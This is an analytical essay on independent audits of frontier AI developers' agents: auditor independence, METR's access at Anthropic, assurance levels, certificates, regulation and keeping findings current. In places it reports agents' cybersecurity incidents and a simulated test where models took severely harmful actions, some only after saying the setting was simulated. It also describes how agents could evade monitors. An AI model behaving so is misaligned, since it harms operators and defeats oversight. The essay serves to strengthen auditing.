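OpenAI chose the questions, and so settled much of what its examiners could conclude. Most companies that commission an examination of their own agents have the same power, and they can use it without hiding anything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for the leading AI developers and warns of "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many systems, including unfinished models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-behaved system can reach a correct conclusion that misleads anyone who applies it to the rest. The same thing can happen when a company has a purchasing agent and a warehouse agent but offers only the purchasing agent for examination.

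### Payment and the choice of examiner

The fee limits how many orders the examiner can check, and therefore how strong the conclusion can be. At five minutes per order, an examiner with a budget of 20 hours can check 240 orders. If those are a random sample and all of them comply, the examiner can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.3% of all orders broke the mandate. That does not support a claim that "at least 99% complied", even if nobody has pressured the examiner.

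Dependence on the client is harder to see. Brundage and colleagues say payment should never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or access to depend on a favourable finding. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Those limits are hard to apply in an industry with so few large developers, because an examiner with six clients who pay equal fees gets about 17% from each.

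METR charges no fees and is funded by donations. Its *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026. It does accept access and free use of models from the companies it assesses, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A company therefore can't threaten to stop paying METR, but it can still withdraw access.

The companies also pick their examiners. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts see this as a concern at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues point to recurring problems in other industries where companies choose their own auditors, and want progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. For the purchasing agent, the lender could choose and pay the examiner, and make access to the records a condition of the loan. The company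 would still hold the records, but it could no longer choose the examiner who requests the fewest.

### Access and the right to publish

In October 2026 Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. NDTV describes three tiers of access that the company is developing:

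| Tier | What the evaluator can see | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named |
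| Third | Roughly what an employee on Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of customer data matters most when examining agents' conduct, because records of what an agent did for a customer will usually contain that customer's data. METR may therefore be able to say much more about agents that Anthropic runs for itself than about those its customers use.

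Access is also of limited use without time to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and to leave some unreviewed. His objection is fair against any broad conclusion METR might draw about the company, but weaker against a narrow one, since six people can test a random sample from a well-defined population.

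Publication rights affect the evidence even when the company doesn't use them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But under such terms, readers see only the reviews the company was willing to release, and they may never learn that a vetoed review existed.

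According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic heavily redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions on safety grounds but acknowledged that the material was also commercially sensitive, so Anthropic was deciding what to redact while having a commercial interest in the outcome. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes of this kind to arbitration.

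They would also let the company correct factual errors at fixed points and would record its objections, so that readers could see how the auditor dealt with them. They want auditors to be free to change the scope during the work, because important problems may emerge only then. This seems to conflict with settling the population and criteria before seeing any results, but an examiner can do both by reporting on the original population as planned and treating anything added later as a separate investigation, stating when and why it was added.

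### Anthropic's agreement with METR on its incidents

Anthropic announced on 9 September, in its assessment of the four cybersecurity incidents, that METR would investigate them independently. The agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

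As written, these terms are broader than the ones OpenAI set in July. Transcripts from other months would let METR ask whether the incidents were part of a pattern, a question the OpenAI agreement left out. The weak point is the extension, which requires Anthropic's consent. Anthropic intends to consent but is not obliged to.

If the eight weeks began on the day of the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR published two reports about Anthropic the next day, but neither contains the results of this investigation. One is about research speed and, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents. The other reviews a section of Anthropic's August risk report.

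No findings from the incident investigation appear to have been published by early December, and it is not publicly clear whether the two sides extended it. METR's list of updates contained no such report in late November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits METR's published investigation of OpenAI's agents. Until findings appear, the agreement shows what Anthropic was prepared to allow, but not whether its own account of the incidents is right.

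### The levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show readers how much an audit can support. Each level adds to the access of the one below:

| Level | Access and duration | Example of a permitted claim | What an auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; use of several model versions, their reasoning, and some internal information | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
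| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to the main systems, samples of logs, decision records, staff interviews | The company's capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas nobody sampled; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
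| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; full organisational access for several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on hardware | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to evade it | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described AAL-2 as achievable by the middle of the year, AAL-3 as at least very difficult, and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. METR's current access at Anthropic is closest to AAL-2, since it includes internal systems but not the authority to examine everything.

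In accountancy, limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the examiner accepts. An AAL combines that risk with the length of the work, the depth of access and resistance to deception. An examiner with a complete payment ledger could therefore give reasonable assurance that no order went to a sanctioned supplier, even with far less access than AAL-3 requires.

The levels also include few requirements about counting. At AAL-2, auditors receive samples of logs and assume that the areas they sampled represent the rest. An examiner who sampled the purchasing agent's recorded orders at random from a full list would not need that assumption, but the description of AAL-2 does not require such a list. A lender could therefore read an expensive, thorough AAL-2 report on the purchasing agent and still not know how many of the 48,000 orders it covered.

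Some contributors work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, such as METR and the AI Underwriting Company. That is a reason to treat the case for wide adoption with some care, but it does not affect the distinctions between the levels.

### What existing certificates cover

A company is more likely to show its customers one of four existing credentials than an AAL report. None of the four was designed to establish whether an agent's past actions complied with its mandate.

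| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Does it test actual actions over a period? | How it states scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A service provider's controls over security and related matters | It tests how controls operated over a period, often on a sample of real events, but not whether each of the agent's actions complied | The company's description of its system, the dates, the categories covered, and any suppliers carved out |
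| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system through which an organisation governs its AI | No; auditors may look at past records, but as evidence about the management system | A short statement of the activities covered, with a separate document listing the controls that apply and the reasons for excluding others |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents, together with technical tests of the agents | It tests responses to scenarios that testers create, and repeats the tests during the life of the certificate | The agent products that the company puts forward |
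| STAR for AI | An organisation's AI controls, through a self-assessment or outside certification | No | An entry in a public registry, with the company's answers about its controls |

SOC 2 comes closest. An auditor testing the approval step might select 25 large orders from the quarter and look for the approvals, as an examiner of conduct would. But the test would miss split purchases unless the company had chosen to describe a control against splitting.

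ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. These requirements make the certificate more trustworthy, but the audit still does not test an agent's actions. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year, so the company could replace its purchasing agent several times under one certificate.

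The AI Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 is the only one of the four written specifically for agents. Its certificate lasts a year and depends on new technical tests at least every quarter. Repeating the tests partly addresses the problem of conclusions going out of date, but the tests only evaluate the agent in test scenarios. A test in October can show that the agent resisted a fake supplier's attempts to manipulate it, but not what the agent bought in August.

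The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, launched STAR for AI in 2025. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the Alliance's list of AI controls. The second level adds certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Readers need to know which level a company holds, because the name "STAR" alone doesn't show whether anyone outside the company has checked anything.

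### Rules that are now taking shape

In the United States, the closest thing to a duty to hire an examiner is a voluntary pledge. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

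The pledge leaves open what the auditors should count, which agents and months they should cover, and what a company may exclude. A company could meet the first deadline by contracting for a review of its written policies. Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the control standards are due, which adds to the problem. Even strict standards for internal controls naturally lead to tests of those controls. The standards could still require a company to keep a list of its agents and report how many actions each took, which would give a later examiner a population to start from.

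The EU AI Act is binding, but its logging duties cover only high-risk systems. The Article 12 logging duty now starts in December 2027 instead of August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers and deployers must also keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period.

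Six months is short for an examiner. If the minimum applied to the purchasing agent, the company could delete its early July records in early January, and an examiner who started in February would find the first weeks of the quarter missing. An ordinary purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, so the company may have no logging duty under the Act. The Act requires a high-risk system to record events relevant to certain purposes, such as identifying risks. It does not require a second record from outside the operator's control, a count to check the log against, or a list of actions that an examination left out.

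### Why a true report may say little about today's agent

Readers usually want a finding about July to September so they can infer that the agent still behaves the same way. That inference goes out of date, even though the finding remains true of those months.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how quickly a conclusion can go out of date. The review, published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the 113 days in between, Anthropic finished training at least two more internal models, according to The Indian Express. METR included the July date in its main conclusion, which is good practice, but a reader in November had more reason to worry about the later models.

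The gap also matters more when development speeds up. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that pace, a rise in scores that used to take six months takes a little over three. Benchmark scores do not measure obedience, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly a finding about conduct goes out of date.

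Behaviour can also improve. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so their rate in a real setting could be different. Even so, judging them by a report on Mythos 5 would probably be too harsh.

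An agent's conduct can change while its software stays the same. The purchasing agent may face a shortage in November that makes approved suppliers hard to find, or a seller may learn which product descriptions persuade it. A report on a quarter when neither happened gives little evidence of how the agent would act if one did.

### Expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to put an end date on the conclusion. It costs nothing to add, and it stops a company from showing the same report to lenders two years later. The difficulty is choosing the date. Suppose the company makes a material change to the agent every three months on average, at unpredictable times. The chance that the agent is unchanged t months after the examined period is e^(−t/3):

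| Months since the end of the examined period | Chance that the agent is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 61% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 12 | 2% |

If the examiner takes six weeks to finish the report, there is a 39% chance that the agent will have changed before the report comes out. An expiry date six months after the period would leave most readers relying on a report about an earlier version. An expiry date early enough to prevent this would require the company to pay for new examinations almost continuously, even in quarters when nothing had changed. Expiry dates therefore work best as a backstop for changes that nobody noticed.

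### Retesting after listed changes

The report can list the conditions on which its conclusion rests instead of giving an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues suggest listing the model version, the safety configuration and how the company deploys the system, with clear criteria for which changes require re-evaluation. After such a change, the certificate drops to a lower status until someone has reviewed it. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

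For the purchasing agent, the list might include a new model, a new tool, a higher spending limit, a change to the approval step, and a change to what the system logs. A retest of 299 orders, enough to rule out a violation rate of 1% if none contains a violation, would take about 25 hours, which is reasonable a few times a year. If the company adjusted the agent every week and each adjustment required a retest, the 13 retests in a quarter would take about 324 hours, nearly three times as long as the reading for the original examination.

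Frequent retests also give a bad agent more chances to pass. If each of the 13 versions broke the mandate in 1% of its orders, each would have a 5% chance of a clean sample, and the chance that at least one passed would be 49%.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new review. Several small changes can add up to a large one even if none of them is on the list. The company may also not know about a change if the firm that supplies the model updates it without notice.

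A new version has no past actions to examine. The examiner can either wait until it has placed enough real orders, accepting the risk in the meantime, or test it in a simulation before release, though simulations miss what their designers did not think of. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct as serious as the four incidents, because the company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and expects that other gaps remain.

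### Continuous testing

The third remedy is to test continuously. Coded rules can check each order as it arrives. The two-stage review flagged 488 orders over the quarter, or about five a day, which a person could read in under half an hour. Building a reliable feed from the payment ledger and keeping the rules up to date with the mandate would take more work. Extensive continuous monitoring of a whole AI developer is part of AAL-3 and costs several million dollars a year, but monitoring one agent against three clear rules is a far smaller job.

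Its main weakness is that the checks themselves need repeated testing. The examiner measured the screen's sensitivity on violations that the old agent might commit, and a new model may break the rules in ways that look different. The monitoring can also have vulnerabilities. METR's updates describe two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers attacked the internal systems that monitor agents at Anthropic and at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities each time. An agent that can read the monitor's rules, or learn them from repeated refusals, might find such vulnerabilities too.

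Continuous testing can also compromise the examiner's independence. If the company relies on the examiner's alerts to stop bad orders, the examiner becomes part of the company's controls and will later be judging its own work. One solution is for the company to run the daily checks and the examiner to test them occasionally with planted violations.

The three remedies fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them according to how fast things change, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. The purchasing company could run coded checks on every order and commission a retest whenever it installs a new model or raises a spending limit. It could also have a full examination once a year, with the conclusion about current conduct lapsing after six months unless the examiner confirms that no listed change has occurred. The examiner should not rely on the company's word for this. Because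 the company does not write the model provider's billing records, the examiner can use them to check which version the agent was calling and when.
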